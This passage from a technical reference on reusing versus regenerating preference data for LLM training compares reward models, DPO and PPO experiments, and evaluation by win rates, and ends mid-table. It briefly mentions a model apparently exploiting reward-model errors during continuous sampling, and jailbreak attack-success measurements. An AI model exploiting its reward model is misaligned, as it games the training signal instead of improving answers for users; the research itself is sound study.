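PPO with reward models built on the target's own checkpoint raised the target's score from 54.1 to about 60, roughly what Tülu 3 had achieved with DPO. Reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores but raised the target's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Changing the KL penalty didn't remove the difference.

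The first and third rows isolate the effect of the base model, since the preference data, learning rate and number of passes were the same. Starting from Llama 3.1 Instruct lowered the score by three to four points. Both bases descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so even a difference in post-training seems to be enough to lower the score.

Malik and colleagues describe this as an on-policy and off-policy effect, but it concerns which model the reward model was built from and which prompts it was trained on. This reference has mostly followed a different effect, that of which model wrote the responses in the preference data. The comparison with Skywork data comes closer to that question, because the Tülu 3 data includes responses from the Tülu model itself and the Skywork data comes from other collections. But the prompts changed too, so the experiment can't separate their effect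 from that of who wrote the responses.

In the best-of-16 column, though, the Llama-based reward models were better at choosing among the target's initial responses, so they didn't fail simply because they couldn't judge its writing. The problem appeared once PPO had begun to change the target. One possible cause, which Malik and colleagues didn't test, is a bias they found separately, in which reward models rank text from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models do. PPO might then pull the target toward the style of a different model instead of toward better answers.

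They advise copying the recipe for a good reward model rather than downloading the finished one. A team with old preference data would therefore keep the pairs and train a new reward model from each new target model's own checkpoint. Swamy et al. and Zhang et al. both trained their reward models this way, and their favourable results may depend on it.

### Adapting or refreshing the reward model

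If the reward model is inaccurate on the target's responses, the developer can try to adapt it without new labels. One option is importance weights, which have the problems already described. Another is to train the reward model to ignore the differences between old and new text. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this by adding a second output, called a critic, to the network. The critic learns to distinguish the network's representations of labelled source text from those of unlabelled target text, while the network learns to make the two indistinguishable and still rank the labelled pairs correctly. A developer could get the unlabelled text by sampling from the target model.

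Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound of the form

$$\text{error on target text} \le \text{error on source text} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W$$

Here $K$ limits how sharply the reward can change between similar inputs, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The bound as stated uses the distance between the texts, which training can't change. The method instead shrinks the distance between their representations, and doing so may or may not preserve what matters for quality.

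With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it improved accuracy in three settings and correlation with human ratings in a fourth:

| Labelled text | Unlabelled text | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 |
| Formal rewrites of Reddit posts | The original posts | 0.671 | 0.703 |
| Ten safety examples | The rest of the same dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 |
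| Short arguments | Full student essays | 0.508 | 0.556 |

In the translation experiments, the adapted model did about as well as one trained on labels in the new language. On essays, it still did much worse than a model trained on essay ratings.

None of these settings involves preference data from one language model and new responses from another, which could be harder. When a collection is translated or rewritten, both versions contain roughly the same mixture of good and bad answers, so matching their distributions mostly removes differences in form. But a new model usually writes better answers than its predecessor. In the four-response example, the source mostly writes A and B, while the target mostly writes C and D. A network that made the two collections indistinguishable would have to represent many of the target's good answers like the source's mediocre ones, and so lose the differences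 in quality that the reward model is supposed to detect.

New labels avoid that risk. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches, using responses from recent versions of the chat model, and updated the reward model as the policy changed. Meta's developers warned that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly if it isn't trained on the new responses. Malik and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Llama 3 as other projects that retrained reward models as the policy improved. The old pairs can stay in the training set, so each new batch only has to supply the comparisons they lack.

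### Testing the reward model on the target's own pairs

A developer can test whether the reward model needs a full batch of new labels before collecting one. The target model writes two responses to each of several hundred prompts, and the judge picks the better response in each pair. The developer then compares the reward model's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on old pairs held out from training.

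For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, or 2.3 percentage points with 400 new pairs and an accuracy near 70%. If the held-out set of old pairs is much larger, it adds little uncertainty, so the test can reliably detect a drop of about five points or more. It would probably detect a loss as large as the 6.6 points that LeVine and colleagues measured for translated responses. Detecting a two-point drop would take around 2,000 labels.

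The judge that labels the new responses should also relabel a sample of the old pairs. Otherwise, a change of labeller, such as from GPT-4 to humans, could look like a failure of the reward model.

The reward model may also be less accurate on the new pairs because they are harder. Two answers from the same model are often closer in quality than answers from a strong model and a weak one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a perfect scorer agrees with the judge only 62% of the time when the true rewards differ by 0.5. To check for this, the developer can have a second judge independently label both the old and new pairs. If the two judges also agree much less often on the new pairs, the drop in accuracy is weak evidence of a problem with the reward model. If they agree as often as before but the reward model is less accurate, it needs new data.

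Iterative DPO trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of many samples, and random pairs don't test how well the reward model picks these. Part of the labelling budget should therefore go to pairs that the reward model has selected this way. If the judge often prefers the lowest-scoring response, further training would train the target model towards worse responses.

The Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* chose well among the target's initial responses but still gave poor results in PPO, so one test at the start isn't enough. A second, smaller batch of labels on responses from a checkpoint partway through training would show whether the scores still track the judge's preferences after the target has learned to get higher scores.

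## Deciding how much data to collect from the model itself

Existing preference pairs from other models can be reused without new sampling or labeling, while new pairs from the target model require both. Since 2024, several teams have compared the two, keeping the prompts, judge and training method the same and changing only which model wrote the responses. The teams reached different conclusions about which kind of data works better, partly because they started from very different models.

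### The 2024 experiments

Tang and colleagues wanted to explain why training on fresh samples beat training directly on stored pairs when both methods drew on the same preferences. For each dataset, they trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel the pairs. They then trained the offline policies on the relabeled pairs. They also trained a much smaller preference model on those pairs and used it to judge the online policies' samples. Both the offline and online policies used the IPO loss.

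The researchers then used the gold model to compare the finished policies with a strong baseline, a policy trained on the gold model's own judgements. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online policies generally beat this baseline more often than offline ones did, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Online training did better even though the researchers tried only one setting for it, compared with several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for offline training.

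The starting model had also been fine-tuned on both responses of every pair, so the stored responses resembled its own writing from the outset. The gap therefore mostly arose as training moved the policies away from the starting model. Responses from an unrelated model would differ more from the model's own writing at the outset.

Coverage might explain the gap, because an online run includes responses from a series of improving policies. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all of the roughly 128,000 pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. When the pairs were shuffled, they worked little better than the stored offline pairs, even though the responses and labels were the same.

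So it matters when the model trains on a pair. A pair from late in the run compares two responses that the starting model would hardly ever write, so training that model on it does little to improve its usual answers. In the convergence theorems for on-policy DPO, the speed comes from better coverage, but here good coverage wasn't enough. Light shuffling did no harm, though, and performance dropped only when the order was heavily scrambled.

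The coverage explanation fit the results better in some cases. On the Chat Arena data, which comes from public side-by-side comparisons of chatbots, the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result. They also matched the online run when the researchers replaced IPO with a "best-of-2" loss, which only trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair. With larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and the shuffled pairs narrowed on two of the three datasets tested. The gap for the original stored pairs also narrowed, but more slowly. Timing may therefore matter less for today's models than it did for most of the policies in these experiments, which had 770 million parameters.

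Tang and colleagues then varied which model generated the offline pairs. They used the starting model and two checkpoints from an online run, taken after 800 and 4,000 training steps. The gold model labelled every pair.

| Who wrote the two responses | Close to the starting model? | Contrast between them | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | Both | Small | Hard to beat |
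| Starting model and step 800 | One | Large | Similar, depending on the dataset |
| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Neither | Large | Poor |
| Step 4,000, twice | Neither | Small | Poor |

Closeness to the starting model helped more than contrast. The last row also shows that good responses aren't enough to produce a large improvement. The step-4,000 policy won most of its comparisons, but a model trained on its pairs improved only slightly.

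### How far away the best responses are

Also in 2024, Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling helps most when the starting model rarely produces the highest-reward responses. If its usual responses are already close to the best ones, older samples work nearly as well.

They tested this with rewards that depended only on length. In one task, shorter was always better, so the ideal response was far from anything the model usually wrote. In another, the ideal was the average length in the dataset. They trained with PPO, drawing between 64 and 256 responses at a time and updating on 64 of them at each step, so with larger draws the later updates used staler responses. Fresher samples led to shorter responses after the same number of updates when shorter was better, but made no significant difference when the ideal was the average length.

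As a simplified example, suppose a model's responses average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and training makes it imitate the shorter of two samples. The shorter of two averages $200 - 50/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 172 words, so one round of training brings the model's average to 172. More passes over the same pairs leave it there. Fresh pairs from the new model would bring it to about 144 if the spread stayed the same, and another fresh batch would lower it further. If the ideal length were 200 words, the model wouldn't need to change.

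DPO is less limited than imitation because it can push a model beyond the responses it trains on. Even so, when shorter responses were better, DPO trained on fresh samples converged faster and ended with better results than DPO trained on stored pairs. The same was true in a third task, where Tajwar and colleagues made 95% of the logged responses artificially short so that the preference data no longer resembled the model's own writing.

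Real preferences usually resemble the first task more than the second, because judges tend to favour longer answers than the starting model gives. Fresher samples again gave higher rewards in a test on more realistic preferences, which used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a gold reward model as judge.

The stale samples in the PPO experiments came from the same model only a few updates earlier, so, unlike a dataset from a stronger model, they contained nothing the model couldn't have written itself. Length is also an easy target, since a model can nearly always write something slightly shorter and improve step by step. A weak model facing a hard question may be unable to improve this way, because none of its samples are much good. In that case, the gap between its samples and the best responses is a reason to use another model's data.

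### Two rounds of training in every order

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of such a case. They trained each model for two rounds and tried every order of old pairs from UltraFeedback and new pairs from the model itself, all labelled by the preference model PairRM. The three main models had very different training histories. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already gone through preference training at Meta, the version of Zephyr 7B had only learned to imitate conversations, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, was a pretrained model that the researchers briefly fine-tuned.

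The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, after correcting for length.

| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Old pairs | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own pairs | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Old pairs | Old pairs | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Old pairs | Own pairs | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own pairs | Old pairs | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
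| Own pairs | Own pairs | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained 3.1 points from the old pairs and 9.5 from its own, while Zephyr gained 12.7 from the old pairs and 5.6 from its own. After a round on old pairs, however, Zephyr gained 3.0 points from a second round on old pairs and 12.5 from a round on its own responses. Zephyr ended at 33.3 when it trained on old pairs first and its own second, and at 22.2 in the reverse order. Phi-2 got worse on its own pairs unless it had already trained on a batch of them, and it gained little from any order.

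Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model doesn't yet produce responses that the judge prefers, so it needs varied examples from other sources. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it already writes reasonably good responses and gains more from high-quality examples, which its own samples now provide.

To check whether the source of the responses alone was the cause, they also trained Zephyr on pairs in which Llama 3 8B wrote both responses. Like UltraFeedback's responses, these were not Zephyr's own, but they all came from one model.

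| Pairs | Zephyr's gain in the first round | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, from many models | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Both responses from Llama 3 8B | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Both responses from Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Llama 3's pairs helped about as much as Zephyr's own, so using on-policy data made no visible difference. UltraFeedback helped more than twice as much, even though a GPT-4 judge usually preferred Llama 3's responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones. Sun and colleagues credit UltraFeedback's diversity, but they measure diversity by how much the log-probabilities of a pair's two responses differ, which is closer to contrast within pairs than to variety across the dataset.

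There may also be a more mundane explanation. Zephyr's answers were very short at first, less than half as long on average as Llama 3's, and the round on UltraFeedback more than doubled their length. The corrected win rate adjusts for length itself, but a model that answers in a word or two has an obvious fault, and training on almost any fuller answers could help fix it.

The second round is also hard to interpret because the repeat round on UltraFeedback apparently reused the same pairs, which would limit the gain regardless of any stages. Llama 3's pairs were new to Zephyr, and training on them closed more than half of the gap between 3.0 and 12.5. The remaining gap, about four points, is a fairer estimate of what Zephyr gained from training on its own responses.

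### Whether the stages predict anything

If the stages are real, a developer should be able to tell which one a model is in before training it. Sun and colleagues propose a test based on an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, whose probabilities agree with the judge's preferences:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1\mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

Under this definition, a response's probability is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. Nobody can sample from $\pi_G$, so the test determines whether the target model or the old dataset is the better substitute, based on whose probabilities agree more closely with the judge's ranking of responses.

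The calculation then simplifies, because a model nearly always gives its own responses higher probabilities than another model's (in 84% to 97% of comparisons in the researchers' checks). Each model, target or source, therefore agrees with the judge roughly whenever the judge prefers that model's response. The developer only has to compare the target's responses with the source's old ones on the same prompts and count wins. If the target wins more than half, the test result favors using the target's own pairs.

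Sun and colleagues used 2,000 prompts, with two responses from each side and four comparisons per prompt. They estimate the cost at 3.2% of one pass of DPO training. The next table gives the share of comparisons that the target's responses won and the kind of pairs that then worked better. (The published definition gives the opposite share, but only this reading fits the paper's procedure and conclusions.)

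| Target model | At the start | After a round on old pairs | After a round on own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.62, own | 0.66, own | 0.69, own |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.40, old | 0.66, own | 0.58, old |
| Phi-2 | 0.23, old | 0.25, old | 0.23, old |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.35, old | 0.47, old | 0.38, old |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.22, old | 0.26, old | 0.24, old |

The test was right in 14 of 15 cases, but four of the correct cases involve differences of less than 0.6 points in win rate, which could easily be chance. A cruder rule, using the model's own pairs whenever its current AlpacaEval win rate is above 20% and old pairs otherwise, would have been right in all 15. That threshold was picked after seeing the results, so the perfect score doesn't make it the better rule. But it does mean that these experiments can't distinguish the two-stage account from the simpler idea that stronger models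 learn more from their own responses.

The test's only wrong prediction was for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. Zephyr won 58% of comparisons, yet gained 8.5 points from old pairs and only 5.5 from new ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged them. The GPT-4 check was also stricter because it compared Zephyr's responses only with UltraFeedback's chosen responses, instead of with both chosen and rejected ones. The result suggests that PairRM rated Zephyr differently from the GPT-4 judge used in AlpacaEval. Developers should therefore run the test with the judge whose preferences will ultimately matter.

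The researchers repeated the experiments for three of the models with SLiC-HF, an alternative to DPO, and the test's results were again mostly correct. The exception was Llama 3, which won 66% of comparisons after a round on old pairs, but a round on its own pairs then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. They suspect the loss function, since DPO caused no such collapse.

The test has some predictive value, but the stages add little to it. Sun and colleagues point out that a model can be in both stages at once, relative to different datasets or judges. The test measures whether the target model already writes better responses than those in the old data.

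### Reasoning, taste and a different source model

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, got quite different results with two models similar to Llama 3 and Zephyr. They compared old pairs, pairs from the starting model, and an equal mix of both, keeping the total number of pairs the same. A large reward model labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for pairs based on UltraFeedback and on HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset.

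| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | Same model, HelpSteer2 | Tülu 3 8B supervised, UltraFeedback | Same model, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 24.4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Old | 27.9 | 24.8 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| Own | 27.3 | 25.1 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Half and half | 29.4 | 29.1 | 20.6 | 21.1 |

Old and new pairs were almost equally good for both models. According to the two-stage account, Llama 3.1 should have gained much more from its own pairs. The Tülu checkpoint should probably have gained more from old pairs, because it starts at about the same win rate as Zephyr and also had only supervised training. The two studies used different judges and training settings, which might explain the mismatch, and Li and Khashabi say they may not have tuned their settings perfectly. Still, the large differences that Sun and colleagues found for particular models don't carry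 over reliably to closely related models.

The mixture scored highest in every column. The paper's headline improvement of 6.03 points over using a single kind of data matches the average for the Tülu model alone. For Llama 3.1, the same calculation gives 3.0 points. Among the ratios Li and Khashabi tried, equal parts worked best.

The overall averages hide differences between subjects. For Llama 3.1, training on its own pairs beat training on old ones by 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and 7.0 on coding, but did 2.9 points worse on creative writing and 3.3 points worse on personal recommendations. Answer length didn't explain the pattern. One plausible reason is that a model's own samples can include correct solutions, while its stories and recommendations tend to resemble one another. These differences are uncertain, though, because AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts in total, and a win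 rate near 27% on a category of 100 prompts would have a standard error of more than four points.

Old data may help by adding variety, but when Li and Khashabi tried the simpler approach of drawing more varied responses from the target model, Llama 3.1, the win rate fell. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowered it slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2%, and explicitly asking the model for different answers lowered it to 21.4%. The responses became more varied but worse. UltraFeedback's variety comes from other models, some of them much stronger, so it doesn't come with this drop in quality.

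In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) changed only the source model of the preference data. They sampled 64 responses per prompt from EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, and used a reward model to choose the best response and a fairly poor one for each DPO pair. They trained EuroLLM on these pairs, and separately on pairs built the same way from the responses of a smaller model, Aya 3B. The table shows the change in benchmark scores, averaged over seven languages.

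| Who wrote the pairs | A separate model for each language | One model for all languages |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B itself | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Aya 3B | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the responses matters, not their quality, but the experiment doesn't support so firm a conclusion. Aya scored lower than EuroLLM in every language, so its responses were probably worse, as well as coming from a different model. The researchers also sampled from Aya at a temperature of 0.1 and from EuroLLM at 0.7, which would have made Aya's responses more alike and reduced the contrast within pairs. The differences are also tiny. In the first column, Italian accounts for the whole advantage, and without it both averages are about +0.2. Pairs from a stronger outside model, sampled at the same temperature, would be a better test.

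### Closeness against contrast

The results of Tang and colleagues seem to contradict delta learning. They found that contrast between two responses did little without closeness to the starting model, whereas Geng and colleagues found that contrast between two weak foreign models was enough to improve a stronger one. Their experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Tang and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
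|---|---|---|
| Target model | T5 models, mostly with 770 million parameters | Mainly Llama-based models with 8 billion |
| Starting point | Fine-tuned on the dataset's own responses | Broad supervised training on other data |
| Contrasting pairs | Two checkpoints from online training | Two small models from the same family |
| Quality of the pairs | Well above the target's level | Around the target's level or below |
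| Loss | IPO | DPO |
| Measure | Win rate against a very strong policy | Average over eleven benchmarks |

The difference in measures could explain part of the disagreement. A small improvement may barely show in comparisons with a policy that the gold model helped train, while a benchmark average would show it. IPO also trains toward a fixed gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, while DPO keeps widening that gap, so DPO may extrapolate further from the same contrast.

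The quality of the pairs seems the most likely explanation. In the two datasets that made Geng and colleagues' target model worse, even the *rejected* responses came from much stronger models. The pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 have the same problem, assuming that 800 steps of online training had already improved the model substantially. When Tang and colleagues paired the starting model's responses with those from step 800, the rejected response was usually at the target model's own level, and the pairs worked well. If this explanation is right, contrast helps as long as the rejected response is no better than what the target model already writes.

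The Zephyr experiments support the same conclusion. In the first round, training on UltraFeedback's contrasting pairs worked better than training on Zephyr's own pairs or Llama 3's, although UltraFeedback's came from other models and were often of modest quality. However, neither closeness to the model nor contrast is a good way to filter a stored dataset. When Li and Khashabi trained Llama 3.1 on subsets of UltraFeedback, the pairs with the highest total reward beat both the pairs most probable under the model and those with the widest gap in reward, except when they kept half of the dataset.

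A direct test would vary the two properties independently in one experiment. It would train the same target on close pairs and foreign pairs, each with small and large gaps in quality, and use one judge to label all four sets. The average quality of the responses would have to be the same in every set, a condition none of these experiments met.

### Choosing a plan

A developer with old preference pairs can start with the comparison that Sun and colleagues propose, which is cheap enough to run even with human judges. With 400 prompts and one comparison on each, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a win rate of 62%, like Llama 3's, or 40%, like Zephyr's at the start, from an even split. A result near 50% is little help in deciding which kind of data to prefer.

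If the target clearly loses, the evidence favours training on old pairs first and new ones afterwards. Zephyr benefited most from this order, and the old pairs' labels are already paid for. The developer should repeat the comparison after the first round, because the training may have changed the result. Zephyr's share rose from 40% to 66%, but Phi-2's hardly moved, and paying to label the responses of a model like Phi-2 would probably be a waste. A target that clearly wins can skip the old pairs. Llama 3 did best with two rounds on its own responses, ending four points higher than when the first round used old pairs.

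When the comparison is close, or the model has to handle both reasoning and matters of taste, mixing the two kinds of data is a sensible default. Li and Khashabi kept the total number of pairs fixed in their experiments, so mixing also halved the number of new pairs. They improved the mixture further by keeping only the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest rewards and adding the same number of new ones.

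A developer could be more selective by running the comparison separately for each subject and collecting new pairs from the target model only where they work better than existing ones. For Llama 3.1, that might mean collecting new pairs for mathematics and code and reusing old ones for creative writing. This is an extrapolation, because Sun and colleagues tested only whole datasets. Methods such as MetaAPO automate this kind of selection. *InCo-DPO* reports mixed results across models, which is another reason not to apply one plan to every model.

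The savings depend on the judge. A reward model can score new responses for little more than the cost of compute, and Zhang, Basirat and Elliott scored 1.28 million responses per language this way. Labelling a dataset the size of Tülu 3's with an AI judge such as GPT-4o costs about $10,000, so a developer can afford to replace most old pairs if the new ones are even slightly better. A smaller contract for human labels costs around half a million dollars, so it makes more sense to train a reward model on the old labels, use it to score most of the new responses, and keep human judges for the comparisons that decide which data to use.

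New pairs don't have to be perfectly fresh either. The light shuffling in Tang and colleagues' experiment did no harm, and Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO did about as well when it used each batch of samples for eight updates as for one. Collecting large batches between rounds of training should therefore be adequate, and it suits human labellers better than a constant stream of small requests. In one small comparison on Danish, Zhang and colleagues got better results from pairs EuroLLM generated before training than from pairs it generated during training. They suspect that continuous sampling let the model exploit the reward model's errors.

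Developers of open models have mostly combined preference data from other models with data from the model being trained. Tülu 3 mixed the two in one dataset, while Olmo 3's reasoning model trained on the Qwen pairs first and on its own samples later, during reinforcement learning. Few teams could afford weekly human comparisons like those Meta collected for Llama 2.

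## Checking that the intended preferences transferred

After training on old pairs, new pairs or both, a developer has to check whether the model now behaves as the labels intended. The easiest check is to count how often the model ranks the stored pairs correctly, which needs no new labels. But Tang and colleagues found that this accuracy correlates only weakly with the quality of what a model writes.

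### What ranking the stored pairs measures

DPO software usually reports how often the implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. A stricter test is to check whether the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability.

The implied reward and the model's probabilities can rank a pair differently. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response $e^{40}$ times the probability of the chosen one, which requires a log-probability gap of only 0.2 per token over 200 tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the pair's loss from 0.69 to 0.31 shifts the log-ratio by 10 toward the chosen response. The implied reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the rejected response is still $e^{30}$ times as likely.

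*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) applied the stricter test to open chat models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B. Most of these models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets, and DPO rarely reversed a ranking that the reference model had wrong. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but went in opposite directions once the model had moved far from the reference model.

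Testing a model on stored pairs can give a misleading picture of the answers it generates. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) deliberately marked harmful advice as chosen and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 such pairs. Before training, the model gave the harmful response the higher length-adjusted likelihood in 24.8% of test pairs. SFT on the harmful responses raised this to 54–56%, and DPO raised it to 67–71%, so DPO appeared to make the model more harmful. But when the models answered open-ended questions, 1.2% to 8% of answers were misaligned after SFT, and none of 800 were after DPO. The open-ended questions were unlike the advice prompts in the pairs, which may explain part of the reversal.

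Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a theoretical reason to prefer win rates. They require a measure to score a response higher when the judge is more likely to prefer it, and to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only a form of win rate meets both requirements:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0\mid x)\big)\big]$$

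Here $\pi_0$ is the baseline model and $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy on stored pairs doesn't meet the weighting requirement, because the model may hardly ever write either response in a pair.

### On-policy and off-policy evaluation

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, states the distinction formally. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of prompts, $q$ the distribution of stored responses, and $\ell(x,y)$ a loss between 0 and $L_{\max}$ that measures how badly a response violates the developer's intentions. The on-policy and off-policy risks are

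$$R_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)], \qquad R_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)]$$

Users experience the on-policy risk. The difference between the two satisfies

$$|R_{\text{on}} - R_{\text{off}}| \le 2L_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for a loss that is never negative. Even without it, the bound says little about long texts. Two models rarely write the same long text, so the distance is close to its maximum of 1.

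Razeghi's off-policy risk measures the loss only on stored responses, so it doesn't depend on the trained model. Practical tests also check how the model ranks those responses, but they can still miss a failure. Suppose a user asks for a source that supports a claim, and the loss is 1 for an invented source and 0 otherwise. In the stored pair, the chosen answer gives a real source and the rejected answer is vague, so both have a loss of 0. The model can rank this pair correctly and still invent a source when it writes its own answer.

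| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a real source | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of a vague answer | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Probability of an invented source | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Ranks the stored pair correctly | No | Yes |
| Off-policy risk | 0 | 0 |
| On-policy risk | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Training fixed the ranking and lowered the DPO loss, but the model now invents sources six times as often.

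### Testing the model's own responses

A better test is to sample from the trained model on prompts held out from training, with the settings users will get. The developer also samples from the starting version on the same prompts, and a judge compares each pair of responses without knowing which model wrote which. The order within each pair is randomised because many AI judges favour a particular position. Comparing with the starting version shows what training changed, whereas a high win rate against another baseline may only reflect how good the model already was.

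The judge used to evaluate the trained model should not be the one that labelled its training data. A model can learn that judge's quirks along with its sensible preferences, and the same judge would then reward both. The choice of judge can also reverse a result. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when one version of Mistral 7B was tested with jailbreak prompts, a keyword check counted 89% of the attacks as successful, while GPT-4o counted 3%. A small set of human comparisons can show which automated judge is more reliable.

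The number of comparisons depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. To distinguish a true win rate $p$ from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

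Each comparison should use a different prompt, since several samples for one prompt are not independent. If the judge declares a tie 30% of the time and the developer leaves ties out, getting 780 comparisons with a winner takes about 1,100 prompts.

Testing whether the old or new pairs gave the better model takes fewer comparisons if the two trained models are compared directly rather than each against a common baseline. With a common baseline, detecting a five-point difference between the win rates takes nearly 1,600 comparisons per model if the samples are independent. Many published comparisons of training data use the common-baseline design with only a few hundred prompts.

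Finally, the developer should repeat the test on kinds of prompts that were absent from training. Likewise, the developer should test any reward model on pairs from source models that were absent from its training data.

### Estimating the result from old human feedback

Developers would not need fresh labels if they could work out from old human feedback how people would judge the new model. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, tried to do this with the weighting methods used in search and advertising. In their logs, a source model gives a ranked list of responses and a person reorders them. From these logs, they estimated how often a person would prefer the new model's first response to the others in its list.

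The basic method gives each logged list an importance weight. Their improved version relies on the assumption that a person's preference doesn't depend on the order of the list, so only the *set* of responses needs a weight. For pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\nu_{\text{target}}(S_i)}{\nu_{\text{source}}(S_i)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{target}}(y_w)+\pi_{\text{target}}(y_l)}$$

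where $\nu(S)$ is the probability that a model produces those two responses in either order. The second factor is a graded form of ranking accuracy, and the weight corrects for how often the target would have produced that pair.

In the running example with responses A to D, suppose each model writes two different responses to every prompt. The source produces an A–B pair 71% of the time and the target only 5%, so such a pair has a weight of about 1/15. A C–D pair has a weight of about 196, because the source almost never produces one. The new weighting therefore reduces the variance but doesn't fix the poor coverage.

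Bhargava and colleagues also combined a reward model's predictions of the outcome with weights in doubly robust estimates. In simulations with seven possible responses, the doubly robust estimate based on sets was the most accurate when the reward model had the right form. When they made the reward model wrong enough, its predictions alone became less accurate than the weighted estimates.

A test with language models used 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven responses per prompt. Phi-3 was the source, and the test evaluated mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. The set-based weights worked best for lists of more than two responses. For pairs, the reward model did well mainly because the two best responses were usually close in quality, so guessing 50% for each was nearly right.

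This was easier than evaluating free text. The seven responses came from other popular models, and the researchers used Phi-3 and Llama 3 only to assign them probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. The method needs a fixed list of candidate responses, known probabilities under both models, and a source model that can produce any response the target model can.

This score also estimates something different from a win rate against the starting version. A model can score 90% by reliably putting the less bad of two poor answers first, and about 50% if it wavers between two excellent answers.

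Old feedback can replace fresh labels for a system that picks from a short list, such as approved customer-service replies, if the system recorded its probabilities and the new prompts and judges are similar to the old ones. The effective sample size should also be at least several hundred. For freely written answers, estimates from old feedback could at most help a developer choose which of several similar checkpoints to send to human judges.

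### Learning the source's style

A model can fit preference labels without learning the judge's criteria. If a strong model wrote every chosen response and a weak one wrote every rejected response, training can lower the loss by making the target model's answers resemble the strong model's, whether or not they improve.

Wang and colleagues studied this in six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, built preference pairs from different sources and trained each model with DPO. They then used GPT-4o to measure how often prompts from a jailbreak benchmark produced a fully harmful answer. The last column averages the results for the six models.

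| Chosen response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response from the dataset | Target's own | 57% |
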